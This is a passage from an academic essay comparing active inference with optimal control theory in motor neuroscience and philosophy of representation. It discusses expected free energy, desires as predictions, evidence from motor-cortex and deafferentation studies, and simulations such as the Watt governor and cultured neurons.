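So far the prediction of 90° has come from nowhere. It has to come from a choice, such as the choice to pick up the cup, and active inference needs to explain choices without a value function. Hipólito and colleagues say that it replaces value with a prior preference over sensory outcomes. In an earlier version of their paper, they add that on longer timescales, such as those of planning, agents minimise expected free energy. This is a score for a policy, a possible course of action, and its standard form is

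G(π) = KL[Q(o|π) || P(o)] + E[H(P(o|η))]

Here π is a policy, o is a sensory outcome and η is a hidden state of the world. Q(o|π) is the probability of each outcome if the agent follows the policy, and P(o) is the prior preference. The first term, risk, measures how far predicted outcomes depart from preferred ones. The second, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty (H) about the outcome that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. Agents favour policies with low scores.

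Consider an animal whose prior preference gives food a probability of 0.9 and no food a probability of 0.1. It can search one of two places, and there is no ambiguity in either. If searching the first yields food with probability 0.8, the score is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.04

If searching the second yields food with probability 0.3, the score is

0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.03

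The animal therefore searches the first place. It expects to find food, in the special sense that P(o) gives food a high probability, and the calculation has no separate term for food being good.

Ambiguity makes a difference when two policies are equally likely to yield food. Suppose one bush has an 80 per cent chance of being full of berries and is otherwise bare. Another always has some berries, but the animal finds them on only 80 per cent of its visits. The risk is about 0.04 in both cases. There is no ambiguity at the first bush, because the hidden state determines the outcome. The outcome at the second is uncertain even given the hidden state, which adds about 0.50 to the score. The animal therefore prefers the first bush, where it will also learn something about the bush from the outcome. A single score can thus cover both getting food and finding things out, which the standard model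 of optimal control leaves out.

Active inference keeps something very like a cost function but also takes account of how spread out the agent's predictions are. Hipólito and colleagues express this by saying that the agent minimises a function of its beliefs about states, not of the states themselves. For example, if we treat −ln P(o) as the cost of an outcome, the cost is about 0.11 for food and 2.30 for no food. Risk is then the expected cost of a policy minus the entropy (uncertainty) of its outcomes, which is 0.54 − 0.50 for the policy that yields food with probability 0.8.

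Oddly, the extra term makes a policy that is certain to yield food score worse (about 0.11) than one that fails one time in five (about 0.04). This happens because the animal is trying to match a distribution in which food has a probability of 0.9, and certainty overshoots it. A theorist can fix this by making the preference more extreme. If food has a preferred probability of 0.999, the certain policy scores 0.001 and the other about 0.88. But the number 0.999 then expresses how much the animal wants food, rather than how often it expects, in any ordinary sense, to eat.

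### Whether predictions can replace desires

Philosophers have asked whether a theory that mentions only predictions can explain desire. If the brain's sole aim is to avoid surprise, an animal should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing unexpected would happen. The usual reply is that animals expect to be fed and active, so a dark room would soon surprise them. Colin Klein argued in 2018 that this reply doesn't solve the problem. In his view, proposals that rely on predictive coding either fit the evidence badly or require calculations that no brain could perform. The free-energy principle may avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealised description that is literally false of real animals.

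Clark has defended the view that desires can be a kind of prediction. On this account, to want a cup of coffee is to predict drinking one, and the prediction leads to action instead of giving way to the evidence that the cup is still on the table. Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press replied in 2020 that theories of this kind blur the distinction between beliefs, which we adjust to fit the world, and desires, which we try to satisfy by changing the world. They argued that these theories therefore leave important parts of thought and behaviour unexplained.

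A student may want to pass an exam but expect to fail it. If the desire is a prediction of passing, the student seems to predict both outcomes. Active inference can avoid this contradiction because it uses two distributions. Q(o|π) gives passing a low probability under every available policy, while P(o) gives it a high one. The student then follows the policy that brings the two distributions closest together, which is presumably to study.

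This answers the charge of contradiction, but largely by restoring the distinction the critics wanted. The two distributions respond differently to evidence. After a month of poor foraging, an animal should lower the probability that searching will yield food, but not its preference for food, or it would gradually come to prefer hunger. P(o) therefore has to resist the evidence that changes Q(o|π), and this resistance distinguishes a desire from a belief. The predicted elbow angle must similarly resist evidence for a fraction of a second, so the brain discounts sensations that the arm is still.

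Clark can still say that beliefs and desires are both probability distributions and that the brain handles them with the same machinery. That would be an interesting discovery about their format, but it wouldn't show that the brain can do without states that function as desires, because states with the same format can still have different functions.

### Whether a prediction can be an instruction

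Hipólito and colleagues use the term "instructionism" for the view that skilled action depends on inner instructions. In the strong form, neural representations alone fully specify the movements. In the weak form, the body and its surroundings also contribute, but certain brain structures have the special role of encoding instructions, much as some people think genes encode traits, given a normally functioning cell. Hipólito and colleagues reject both forms because in active inference the brain never needs to compute an explicit motor command.

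Their argument works well against the strong form, because a predicted elbow angle doesn't specify which muscles should contract or how hard. It is less effective against the weak form. They take their account of motor commands from the philosopher Carlotta Pavese, who holds that the content of a command is the outcome of the task, such as the hand being at the cup, and that the command presents this outcome by way of a method, a particular sequence of movements. Active inference removes the method but keeps the outcome, and an instruction can specify an outcome without a method, as when someone tells a taxi driver "the station, please" without giving a route.

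Hipólito and colleagues also defend their account by saying that it doesn't assume that organisms use the generative models in active inference. If only scientists use these models, the brain may contain no predictions, and so none that could serve as instructions. But Hipólito, Friston and Ramstead, three of the four authors, have a theory of meaning that depends on organisms using such models. It is hard to see how they can rely on this use to explain meaning but do without it to avoid the conclusion that predictions serve as instructions.

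Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, offers a way to understand predictions that move the body. She calls a representation directive if it has the function of guiding whatever uses it to bring about a certain condition, as a blueprint guides a builder. It is descriptive if a certain condition must already hold for its users to succeed in the normal way. Some representations are both. A hen's food call has the function of bringing her chicks to her, and it benefits them only if there is food there, so it means both "come here and eat" and "here is food". Millikan thinks such representations are more primitive than pure descriptions or pure directives, because an animal can act on them without combining a belief with a desire.

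Millikan suggests that a human intention is both directive and descriptive, with a single content. My intention to go to town tomorrow guides me there, and when I plan the rest of my day, I can also use it as a description of where I will be. Storing the same information twice would be wasteful. A predicted reach is similar. The spinal cord uses the prediction that the elbow will be at 90° to move the elbow, which doesn't require the elbow to be there yet. Other parts of the brain can use the same prediction to anticipate what the person will see, but this works only if the arm gets there. On Millikan's definitions, the prediction is directive for the spinal cord and descriptive for the visual system.

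On this reading, the prediction isn't false when the brain sends it, because it describes where the arm will be, not where it is. That removes one apparent misrepresentation, although the brain still gives too little weight to signals from the resting arm. But Millikan's account relies on functions that come from selection, and the equations of active inference don't describe these functions. They also don't determine whether a signal to the spinal cord counts as a representation.

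### Ward's test applied to the elbow

Ward's test addresses that last question. She requires that a state can lead to the same outcome by different routes, because she thinks talk of content is useful only if it helps explain why the outcome stays the same. Her main example is a state of a monkey's premotor cortex that leads to grasping and can do so with different combinations of fingers, depending on the object and the hand's starting position. This state passes her test. It would pass even if the monkey had always grasped the same way, as long as the monkey would have adjusted to an obstacle or an injured finger.

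The state must also make a specific contribution to the outcome, so that small changes in the state lead to small changes in the outcome. Parts of the cerebellum, for example, keep the body balanced during a throw but don't represent throwing, because they make the same general contribution to many other actions. The heart fails the test for a different reason, which is that it distributes nutrients only by pumping blood.

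Ward doesn't apply her test to active inference. Doing so gives the following results:

| State | Outcome | Can it produce the outcome in different ways? |
|---|---|---|
| Firing of a single motor neuron | A muscle contracts | No |
| A command that fixes the activity of every muscle | That pattern of activity | No |
| The desired hand position in optimal control | The hand is at the cup | Yes |
| The predicted elbow angle in active inference | The elbow is at 90° | Yes |

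The predicted angle easily meets Ward's standard for a directive representation of the elbow's being at 90°. If the elbow starts at 60°, the reflexes bend it, and if it starts at 120°, they straighten it. If the hand is holding a weight, they make the muscles work harder. The prediction's contribution is also specific, since a prediction of 85° would have stopped the elbow at 85°.

Replacing motor commands with predictions does not seem to avoid inner instructions. Hipólito and colleagues treat a detailed command to the muscles as the clearest case of an inner instruction, but on Ward's account the command is only a trigger, and the prediction that replaces it is a better candidate for a state that represents what to do. Optimal control also has such a state, the goal given to the controller. Active inference and optimal control therefore differ in how the nervous system gets from a goal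 to muscle activity, but both seem to need something that represents the goal.

Ward recognises that her test depends on how finely we distinguish behaviours. A motor neuron releases its chemical signal at many points on a muscle, and it would pass the test if each combination of points counted as a different behaviour. She sketches two replies. The first is that the scientific context determines which differences matter, but then it also determines whether a state represents, which is close to Egan's view. The second is that two behaviours count as different only if the system that uses the state treats them differently, though Ward admits that this may be circular or merely move the problem elsewhere.

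The difficulty also affects predictions. Almost anyone would count bending and straightening the elbow as different behaviours, since they use opposing muscles. But if the brain predicts the length of a single muscle, the reflex can achieve that length only by making the muscle contract more or less, and it is unclear whether contracting more and contracting less are different behaviours or different amounts of one. A prediction might therefore count as a representation at the level of the arm but only as a trigger at the level of the muscle.

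The test may also be too easy to pass. Someone sets a thermostat to 20°, and the system reaches that temperature by heating the house in winter and cooling it in summer. The setting passes for the same reason as the predicted angle. Ward's test doesn't require that a person chose the setting, though that may be why we are happy to call it an instruction. Either simple control systems contain directive representations, or the test needs a further condition, perhaps one about what the outcome does for the system.

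Egan could accept everything in the table and still treat the content as a gloss. Her theory proper can include the fact that the same signal leads to the same elbow angle through different muscle activity. For Egan, the signal and the reflexes already explain this constancy, but Ward would answer that talk of content is what explains it. They can still agree to look in the nervous system for a signal that leads to the same limb position from different starting points.

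Adams and colleagues cite experiments in which stimulating a point in a monkey's motor cortex for half a second moved the arm to a particular place, regardless of where the arm started. We would expect this if the signal specified an outcome rather than a fixed pattern of muscle activity. But they acknowledge that the method is controversial, because such long stimulation is unnatural and can override the cortex's normal activity.

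## Experiments on whether the brain sends motor commands

Ramstead and colleagues set motor commands aside partly because "empirical evidence is lacking for explicit instruction-like motor commands in the brain". They cite Hipólito and colleagues, who argue mainly that such commands would be hard to compute. But physiologists have recorded from, stimulated and cut the pathways between brain and muscle for more than a century. The clearest evidence for commands to the muscles would be a signal that varies with muscle activity even when the movement stays the same.

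### What cells in the motor cortex track

In 1968 Edward Evarts had monkeys move a handle with the wrist while he recorded from motor cortex cells that send axons towards the spinal cord. He varied the load, so the same movement could require different forces. The activity of most of the cells varied more closely with the force than with the movement.

In 1982, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues studied monkeys moving an arm in eight directions from the same starting point. Of the 323 cells active in the task, 241 changed their firing in an orderly way with direction. Each of these fired most for a preferred direction and less for directions further from it.

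The direction of a movement and the muscle activity that produces it usually change together, so Shinji Kakei, Donna Hoffman and Peter Strick separated them in 1999. They had a monkey move its wrist in the same directions with its forearm in three postures, because turning the forearm changes which muscles are needed to move the hand upwards. Of 88 cells, 28 changed their activity as muscles do, while 44 responded to the direction of movement in space regardless of which muscles produced it.

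The 28 muscle-like cells make "lacking" too strong a word, and the 44 others fit a signal that specifies an outcome. But each model can also explain the cells that seem to favour the other. Emanuel Todorov showed in 2000 that a cortex directly controlling muscles would contain cells tuned to direction, because of how muscles work. Adams and colleagues count tendon sensors, which respond to force, among the sources of proprioception, so a cell that tracks force could be predicting the tension those sensors will detect.

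Mark Churchland, Krishna Shenoy and colleagues questioned in 2012 whether single cells stand for fixed quantities. When monkeys reached, the combined activity of many motor cortex cells followed a rotating pattern that was similar across reaches. Such a pattern could generate muscle activity without any cell standing for force or direction. This counts equally against the simple view that each cell stands for one instruction and the view that each stands for one predicted joint angle. Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025) suggest in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions* that similar rhythms in a neighbouring area could time a sequence of predictions.

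### Whether the wiring suits predictions

Adams and colleagues tried to settle the question with anatomical evidence. In the visual system, connections that ascend the hierarchy mostly drive their target cells, while descending ones mostly modulate how those cells respond to other input. They argue that a command should drive its target, whereas a prediction should modulate it. If active inference is right, descending motor connections should therefore be mostly modulatory, like descending visual ones.

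Their review brings together several measurements of the input to the monkey's primary motor cortex:

| Measurement | Input from sensory areas | Input from higher motor areas |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the neurons projecting to it, in three animals | 1–17% | 11–31% |
| Share of its recorded cells that responded when researchers stimulated the source | 90% | 30% |
| Share of activated cells affected by blocking NMDA receptors | 10% | About 55% |
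| Share of activated cells affected by blocking other glutamate receptors | 83% | About 55% |

The first two rows compare a higher sensory area with premotor cortex, and the last two compare primary sensory cortex with the supplementary motor area. NMDA receptors respond strongly only when the receiving cell is already active, which suits a modulating role. The higher motor areas send more connections but drive fewer cells, as Adams and colleagues expected.

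One of the anatomical tests by Adams and colleagues gave a less clear result. Ascending visual connections start mainly in the upper layers of the cortex and descending ones mainly in the lower layers, whereas motor connections in both directions start largely in the upper layers. Adams and colleagues therefore compared the proportions starting in the upper and lower layers. They acknowledge that few reports describe where the connections end.

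Another difficulty is the premise that motor commands must drive muscles the same way in every context. An optimal feedback controller uses an estimate of the limb's position, so its commands can also depend on posture. Adams and colleagues cite an experiment in which magnetic pulses to the motor cortex produced different muscle activity depending on whether the wrist was bent or extended. They concede that feedback from the wrist to the cortex could explain the difference. They also allow descending predictions to have both driving and modulatory effects, so finding a driving connection would not count against active inference.

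The motor cortex also has little layer 4, where sensory areas receive much of their ascending input. Adams and colleagues explain this by proposing that reflexes remove most motor prediction errors before they reach the cortex. However, Naoki Yamawaki and colleagues reported in 2014 that the mouse motor cortex does have a layer 4, with typical input from the thalamus.

A more specific prediction has more support. Adams and colleagues expected that the cells sending predictions towards the muscles would not also project to the movement-related thalamus, because signals to the muscles must anticipate the near future, while predictions of incoming sensations must allow for delays. In 2018 Michael Economo and colleagues found two types of output cell in the mouse motor cortex, one projecting to the thalamus and the other to movement centres in the brainstem. But separate pathways would also be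 consistent with the brain sending motor commands, and Economo and colleagues describe the second type of cell as producing them.

### Why a self-produced touch feels weaker

In the force-matching task, a device presses on a person's finger and the person then reproduces the force. Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues reported in 2003 that people pressed too hard with a finger of the other hand, but were much more accurate when using a joystick to control the device. Apparently a force feels weaker when one produces it directly. When pairs of volunteers took turns matching the force they had just received, the force rose by an average of 38 per cent per turn. Noham Wolpe and colleagues later found this weakening in 98 per cent of 325 adults aged 18 to 88.

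Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues studied tickling with two linked robots. People moved one robot with the left hand, and the other stroked the right palm. This touch felt less tickly than one the experimenters produced, but it became more tickly as they delayed it by up to 300 milliseconds or rotated its direction.

On the optimal control account of both results, the brain subtracts the forward model's prediction of the touch from the sensation. A delayed or rotated touch doesn't match the prediction, so the brain subtracts less of it.

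Active inference attributes the weakening to the brain's need to discount signals that the body is still, which *The Many Roles of Precision in Action* describes as a condition for starting a movement. Brown and colleagues reproduced the force-matching results in simulations by lowering sensory precision, and the illusion disappeared without this reduction. But a general loss of precision doesn't explain why a short delay makes a touch more tickly. Also, the weakened sensation in both experiments is in the hand that receives the touch, whereas movement requires the brain to discount signals from the hand that moves.

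Defenders of active inference can answer that the brain also predicts the touch, since the theory includes predictions for every sense. The theory then fits better, but it explains the specific part of the weakening in much the same way as optimal control does.

Experiments by Emily Thomas and colleagues complicated both accounts in 2022. An expected touch during action felt more intense than an unexpected one, which is hard to reconcile with subtraction. Xavier Job and Konstantina Kilteni replied in 2023 that a related enhancement in the same study depended on the condition used for comparison.

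Many studies try to isolate prediction by comparing active with passive movement. In *Predictive neural processing of self-generated hand and tool actions*, for example, people either moved a handle along a five-centimetre arc or let compressed air move it. *Cortical candidates for self-other distinction based on visual and action cues* notes that passive movements are rarely fully passive, because people feel the push and may move along with it. Even a fully passive condition wouldn't separate the two theories, because both predict that the brain treats movements it produces differently from those it doesn't.

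### Reaching without proprioception

Active inference has more trouble explaining how animals and people move limbs they can't feel. If reflexes move an arm by cancelling the mismatch between its predicted and felt position, losing feeling in the arm should disrupt this process.

When Frederick Mott and Charles Sherrington cut the sensory nerves of monkeys' arms in the 1890s, the animals still seemed to know what they wanted to do, but their movements were clumsy. In a 1979 study, Andres Polit and Emilio Bizzi trained monkeys to point at lights with a forearm they couldn't see, then cut the sensory nerves. The monkeys still pointed to the targets, even when a motor had unexpectedly pushed the forearm away from its starting position. They were less accurate when the experimenters changed the position of the arm relative to the body.

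In 1982, John Rothwell and colleagues described a man whose neuropathy had removed most feeling from his hands. With his eyes closed he could still move his fingers individually and draw figures in the air, but he couldn't fasten his shirt buttons or hold a cup in one hand. According to *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment*, people with this kind of sensory loss typically make well-practised movements surprisingly well but have marked difficulty using feedback to correct their movements.

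Optimal control predicts roughly this combination. Commands can still reach the muscles, but the state estimator has to rely on vision and copies of the commands. Practised movements should therefore remain possible, but errors should build up when the eyes are closed.

The simplest version of active inference, by contrast, predicts that a person without sensation in the arm can't make a controlled reach. Suppose again that the elbow is at 60° and the brain predicts 90°. With normal sensation, the drive to the muscles starts at 30, the difference between the two, and falls to zero as the elbow approaches 90°. Without sensation, the drive stays at 90 if the spinal cord treats the missing signal as zero. If the spinal cord gives the missing signal no weight, the drive is zero and the arm stays still.

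Parr and colleagues reply that vision can compensate for lost proprioception. When some patients close their eyes, their outstretched hands slowly wander, and Parr and colleagues suggest that predictions then reach the muscles unchecked by feedback. This explains the wandering, but a descending signal that moves a muscle without being compared with anything works just as a command would. Parr and colleagues accept this when they appeal to "the equivalence between predictions and commands".

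Vision also can't explain how Rothwell's patient drew figures with closed eyes. *Active inference and robot control* simulated a robot arm with seven degrees of freedom. With noisy proprioception and normal vision, the arm eventually reached its target, but by a poor route. When both senses were degraded enough, it could no longer compensate. The patient, who could still draw without vision, did better than the model.

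A stronger defence of active inference appeals to relearning. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference in Parkinson's disease* describes a man known as IW, who lost touch and proprioception from the neck down at 19. His motor nerves were unaffected, yet at first he couldn't control his movements. He learned to move again by watching his limbs and imagining where they should be, but he still has to think about every action, and a head cold can force him to go to bed. Active inference would lead us to expect his initial helplessness, and he may later have learned to send different signals that work without the usual reflexes. But optimal control would also lead us to expect trouble when the controller suddenly loses track of the limb.

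Muscles could supply part of the missing mechanism because they behave somewhat like springs. A fixed balance of activity between opposing muscles can bring a limb to a particular position without feedback, which would explain how Polit and Bizzi's monkeys corrected for a push they couldn't feel. The descending signal would still specify a position, as active inference holds, but proprioceptive error would not be moving the arm.

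The evidence that people specify positions in this way is mixed. *Control of single-joint movements in deafferented patients* tested two patients on sequences of forearm rotations. With vision, they were about as accurate as other people, and the study concludes that they controlled the size of each movement rather than its final position. If the brain specifies only the size of a movement, a limb that starts 5° too far to the left will also finish 5° too far to the left.

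Losing proprioception also doesn't remove all information about a limb. In *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements*, Miall, Kitchen and colleagues (2018) studied three people with proprioceptive loss, using a device that pushed their arms during reaches. They concluded that people can learn to counteract such pushes without proprioception from the moving limb. But healthy participants could judge a push's direction from the motion of their own heads nearly as well as the patients could without vision. The three patients also learned and retained the task differently from one another, perhaps because each had developed their own strategies.

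Temporary nerve blocks avoid the years of relearning. *The Propagation of Movement Variability in Time* studied reaching in healthy people using a block at the upper arm, and notes that most earlier studies of temporary loss involved simple movements. The first few movements after such a block would be especially informative if the muscles still worked normally. If a practised reach began with its usual muscle activity, that would favour the view that the brain sends motor commands. If the muscles responded far too strongly or hardly at all, that would favour the view that it sends predictions that depend on reflexes.

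### From the cortex straight to motor neurons

In monkeys and humans, some cortical cells connect directly to the motor neurons that contract muscles. They most strongly influence the hand and forearm, and many researchers link them to the evolution of dexterity. These cells fit easily into optimal control accounts, because a command can pass through them without going through a reflex first. Paul Cheney and Eberhard Fetz found in 1980 that many of them fire faster when a monkey exerts a greater steady force with its wrist.

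Under active inference, the descending signal must combine with sensory input somewhere before the muscle contracts. Adams and colleagues suggest that for the faster cells this happens at the motor neuron, where signals from the limb could inhibit it while the cortex excites it. They propose that most of the directly connected cells instead adjust how strongly motor neurons respond to errors. In support, they note that the direct connections are strongest for the small hand muscles, where the stretch reflex is weakest and most needs amplifying.

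This is possible, but amplification can't start a movement without an existing error to amplify. Adams and colleagues also say that their proposal needs a connection from some of these cells to the neurons that tune muscle sensors, and that this connection had not been demonstrated. The weakness of the reflex in the hand fits optimal control at least as well, because something else must produce the movements that the reflex can't.

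Parr and colleagues point out that damage to the descending pathways makes reflexes unusually brisk, and infer that part of these pathways normally dampens them. But the damage also causes weakness, which suggests that the pathways help drive the muscles as well as tune their reflexes.

### Copies of outgoing signals

Animals often need to distinguish sensations they cause from those that come from elsewhere. One solution is to send a copy of an outgoing motor signal to a sensory area. James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig found a single nerve cell in the cricket that does this. It fires when the cricket sings and inhibits the cells that respond to sound. It does this even when the cricket makes singing movements silently, so the inhibition can't be a response to hearing the song.

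Curtis Bell found in 1981 that an electric fish can learn which sensory input to cancel. The fish produces electric pulses and has sensors that detect them. Bell used a drug to silence its electric organ, but its brain kept sending the signal that normally triggers a pulse. He paired that signal with an artificial electric stimulus. After several minutes, the signal alone produced a response in sensory cells roughly opposite to their response to the stimulus, which would help cancel the response to the stimulus.

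Optimal control theory predicts that the brain makes copies of its motor commands, called efference copies, because the theory's forward model takes them as input. Active inference has no efference copy but keeps corollary discharge, which *Active inference and speech motor control* describes as the generative model's predictions for senses other than proprioception. Finding a signal that cancels the sensory effects of one's own movement is therefore consistent with both theories.

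The electric fish is still a difficult case for active inference, because its sensory cells learn their prediction from a signal that triggers its electric organ. That signal doesn't seem to predict how a movement will feel, and no stretch reflex turns it into a pulse. As in optimal control, the outgoing signal comes first and the sensory prediction is derived from it. A defender could restrict active inference to limb movements in mammals, but it would then no longer be a general account of action.

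Eye movements raise a similar problem. Brown and colleagues say that proprioceptive predictions engage reflexes in the brainstem as well as the spinal cord. But Edward Keller and David Robinson found in 1971 that forcibly moving a monkey's eye did not change the firing of the motor neurons they recorded, so its eye muscles seem to lack a stretch reflex. Either some other circuit compares predicted and actual eye position, or the descending signal controls these muscles more directly.

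Simulations show that an agent doesn't always need a copy of its own actions. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compared agents that know which actions they have taken with agents that must infer this from what they observe. Both kinds performed comparably in two navigation tasks. The cricket and the fish show, however, that some nervous systems do use copies of their own actions.

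### Comparing the models directly

Most recent work has compared the two approaches in theory rather than in a single decisive experiment. *Prediction in action* reviews the predictions of active inference about planning, decisions, motor control and adaptation, in response to the complaint that the theory makes few distinctive predictions that could turn out false.

The 2026 review *Active inference and speech motor control* compares active inference with two established models of speech, one in which a skilled speaker relies mainly on commands planned in advance, and one in which the brain uses copies of its commands to estimate where the tongue and lips are. In a common experiment, speakers say "head" but hear something closer to "had". They change their speech to compensate, and all three models can explain this. Active inference gives proprioception a larger role in learning the correction,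 so experiments that alter feeling in the mouth as well as sound could help distinguish the models. The review presents such ideas as hypotheses for future work.

Another obstacle is that some defenders no longer treat the theories as rivals. Parr and colleagues call the main approaches to motor control largely compatible and write that "motor commands are proprioceptive predictions". *The phantastic organ* likewise compares active inference to methods engineers already use for control. If commands and predictions are the same, evidence for one is evidence for the other. Ramstead, an author of both papers, can then no longer support the 2020 theory of meaning by saying that evidence for commands is lacking.

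A sudden nerve block or a recording from directly connected cells could still show whether a descending signal needs sensory feedback to have its effect. If the signal doesn't need feedback and the cells specify muscle force, the result would favor optimal control. If the signal sets a position and reflexes produce the movement, the result would favor active inference. But neither result would show by itself whether the signal has content. Ward and Egan could accept the same recordings and still disagree about whether content is part of the explanation.

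## Simulations, cell cultures and animals that learn by acting

Ramstead and colleagues hold that organisms acquire their contents through histories of active inference. Experiments can test part of this claim, that what a system has done shapes what its internal states track. To isolate the contribution of action, an experimenter has to give two systems the same input and let only one of them control it. If the two systems acted differently and got different input as a result, the input could explain any difference between them.

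### Learning a model while pursuing a goal

In *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (2020), Tschantz, Seth and Buckley simulated a bacterium that searches for the source of a chemical. At each step, the bacterium senses only whether the concentration rises or falls in the direction it is facing. It can then run forward one unit or tumble, which leaves it facing a random direction. It has a prior preference for rising concentrations but starts with random beliefs about how running and tumbling will affect what it senses.

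Tschantz and colleagues call a model action-oriented if its purpose is to support useful behaviour rather than to describe the environment fully or accurately. They compared four ways of choosing actions during learning, and trained 300 models for each combination of strategy and training length. They then tested each agent by placing it 400 units from the source and giving it 1,000 steps to get there, with no further learning. All the agents chose actions in the same way during this test, so any differences came from the models they had learned.

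| Strategy during learning | What the agent seeks | Accuracy of the learned model | Later success in reaching the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Rising concentrations | Lowest | Little improvement with training |
| Epistemic | Information about the effects of its actions | Highest, with random | Improves with training |
| Random | Nothing | Highest, with epistemic | Improves with training |
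| Expected free energy | Both rising concentrations and information | Intermediate | Improves after the least training |

Agents that minimised expected free energy learned to find the source fastest, although their models were less accurate than those of the epistemic and random agents. They spent much of their time running up the gradient, so they learned a lot about that and little else. When Tschantz and colleagues reversed the preference, the agents learned mainly about running down the gradient.

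Agents that pursued only the goal often learned poor models. After 4,000 steps of training, 36 per cent of these instrumental agents had models that couldn't bring them even 50 units closer to the source, while all the agents trained in other ways could get that much closer. Suppose an agent is facing up the gradient and believes that the concentration will still be rising with probability 0.3 if it runs and 0.6 if it tumbles. In fact, running almost always works and tumbling works about half the time. The agent tumbles, lowers its estimate for tumbling to 0.5, and keeps tumbling because 0.5 is still better than 0.3, so it never discovers what running does. An agent that also values information eventually tries running because it knows so little about it, which took about 900 steps in one simulation.

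Tschantz and colleagues conclude that a model can support adaptive behaviour because it is inaccurate, and not just despite being so. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because the successful agents saved time by not learning about situations they seldom met, and this doesn't show that their errors about those situations helped them. Tschantz and colleagues also count the preference for rising concentrations as a false belief that the agent makes true by acting, but prior preferences work at least as much like desires as like beliefs.

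The simulation has other limits. Tschantz and colleagues chose the model's variables in advance and gave the agents the mapping from the chemical gradient to their sensations. They also reduced the weight of the goal to a tenth, to keep it comparable in size to the value of information, so their choice partly determines the balance between the two. They don't present the agent as a realistic bacterium.

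These agents' past actions shaped what their models tracked only by determining what data they received. The learning rule increases a count each time an action leads from one state to another. If a second agent started with the same beliefs and passively received the first agent's full record of actions and observations, it would learn the same model. Acting gave the agents better data, but the simulation gives no reason to think acting contributed anything else to what their states mean.

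### Whether a steam governor contains a model

Tschantz and colleagues programmed a generative model into their agents, so we know the agents contain one. For a living cell or a brain, theorists often have only a description that fits its behaviour. In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020) applied active inference to the Watt governor of a steam engine to examine what such a description can establish.

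In a steam engine's governor, the flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two heavy balls on hinged arms. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing out and up, and a linkage from the arms closes the steam valve. The engine then slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again, until the speed settles. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) recounts how the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as an example of control without representation. A computer doing the same job would start by measuring the engine's speed, whereas the governor's parts just push and pull on one another.

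Near the settled speed, engineers describe the engine with the equation

Δω̇ = −sin(ψ₀) (k/I) Δψ

Δω̇ is the rate at which the flywheel's speed changes, ψ₀ is the angle at which the arms settle, and Δψ is how far the arms are above that angle. I is the flywheel's moment of inertia, and k relates the position of the arms to the force that turns the engine. If ψ₀ is 30°, k/I is 4 and the arms are 0.1 radians too high, the engine slows by 0.2 radians per second every second.

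Baltieri and colleagues derive the same equation by treating the governor as an agent that observes the angle of its own arms. They give it this generative model:

ψ = x + z  
x′ = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

According to the model, a hidden state of the engine, x, produces the observed angle ψ, with some noise z. The hidden state returns to ψ₀ at a rate set by α, apart from random fluctuations w. The derivation then takes four steps:

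1. Baltieri and colleagues write down the free energy of this model, which consists mainly of squared prediction errors weighted by their precision.
2. They make α very large, so the agent's estimate of x goes almost immediately to ψ₀ and stays there.
3. Action then has one error left to reduce, the difference between the observed angle and ψ₀. This gives ȧ = −(∂ψ/∂a) π (ψ − ψ₀), where a is action and π is the precision of the observation.
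4. They set π equal to k/I and ∂ψ/∂a equal to sin(ψ₀), which turns this into the engineers' equation.

The mathematics works, but it describes the governor strangely. If precision equals k/I, doubling the flywheel's inertia halves the reliability that the governor is said to assign to its sensory input. A heavier flywheel does make the engine respond more slowly, but nothing in the governor estimates how reliable its arms are.

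Baltieri and colleagues conclude that looking for the generative model inside the governor would be a category mistake. The noise terms and the very large α express an observer's uncertainty and assumptions. Baltieri and colleagues compare this to Coulomb's law, which lets us calculate the force between two electrons, although it would be odd to say that the electrons calculate it. They also note that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

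With α so large, the governor's estimate stays at ψ₀ whatever the arms do, so the governor does nothing that resembles perception. Someone who believes in internal models can reply that brains differ from governors in this respect, which weakens the example as an argument about brains. The example still shows that we can derive a system's behaviour from a generative model without having found one inside it. Finding a part that does what the model is supposed to do, like the connections Bovet could cut in the robot Facchin discusses, would be better evidence of an internal model.

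*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' article, distinguishes being a model from having one. An observer can interpret the governor as *being* a model of its engine, but a brain that uses a model to draw inferences *has* one. The commentary suggests that we can be justified in saying that a system has a model if this hypothesis leads to testable predictions we would not have made otherwise.

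### Cultured neurons that separate hidden sources

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, made predictions of this kind about cortical neurons from rat embryos, grown in a dish with 64 electrodes. They stimulated the neurons through 32 of the electrodes, in patterns that depended on two hidden sources, each a random sequence of "on" and "off" in a computer. Sixteen of these electrodes each took their value from the first source with probability 0.75 and from the second with probability 0.25, and the other 16 did the reverse. So when only the first source was on, about 12 of the first 16 electrodes gave a pulse, and about 4 of the other 16 did.

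A listener at a party faces a similar problem when two people talk at once and each ear picks up a mixture of their voices. *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* had already found that cultured neurons can learn to separate mixed sources. In the 2023 experiment, Isomura and colleagues gave the neurons one pattern per second for 256 seconds, let them rest for about four minutes, and repeated this 100 times. Some neurons came to respond strongly when the first source was on and weakly when it was off, while others came to respond more strongly to the second source. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many forms of learning require, reduced the change.

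The more distinctive result concerns the course of learning:

1. Isomura and colleagues fitted a simple network model to the neurons' responses in the first ten sessions.
2. They worked out a cost function that the activity of this network reduces.
3. They identified the cost function with the variational free energy of an observer who is inferring two hidden sources.
4. They assumed that changes in the connections between neurons reduce the same quantity, and calculated how these connections should change over the remaining 90 sessions.

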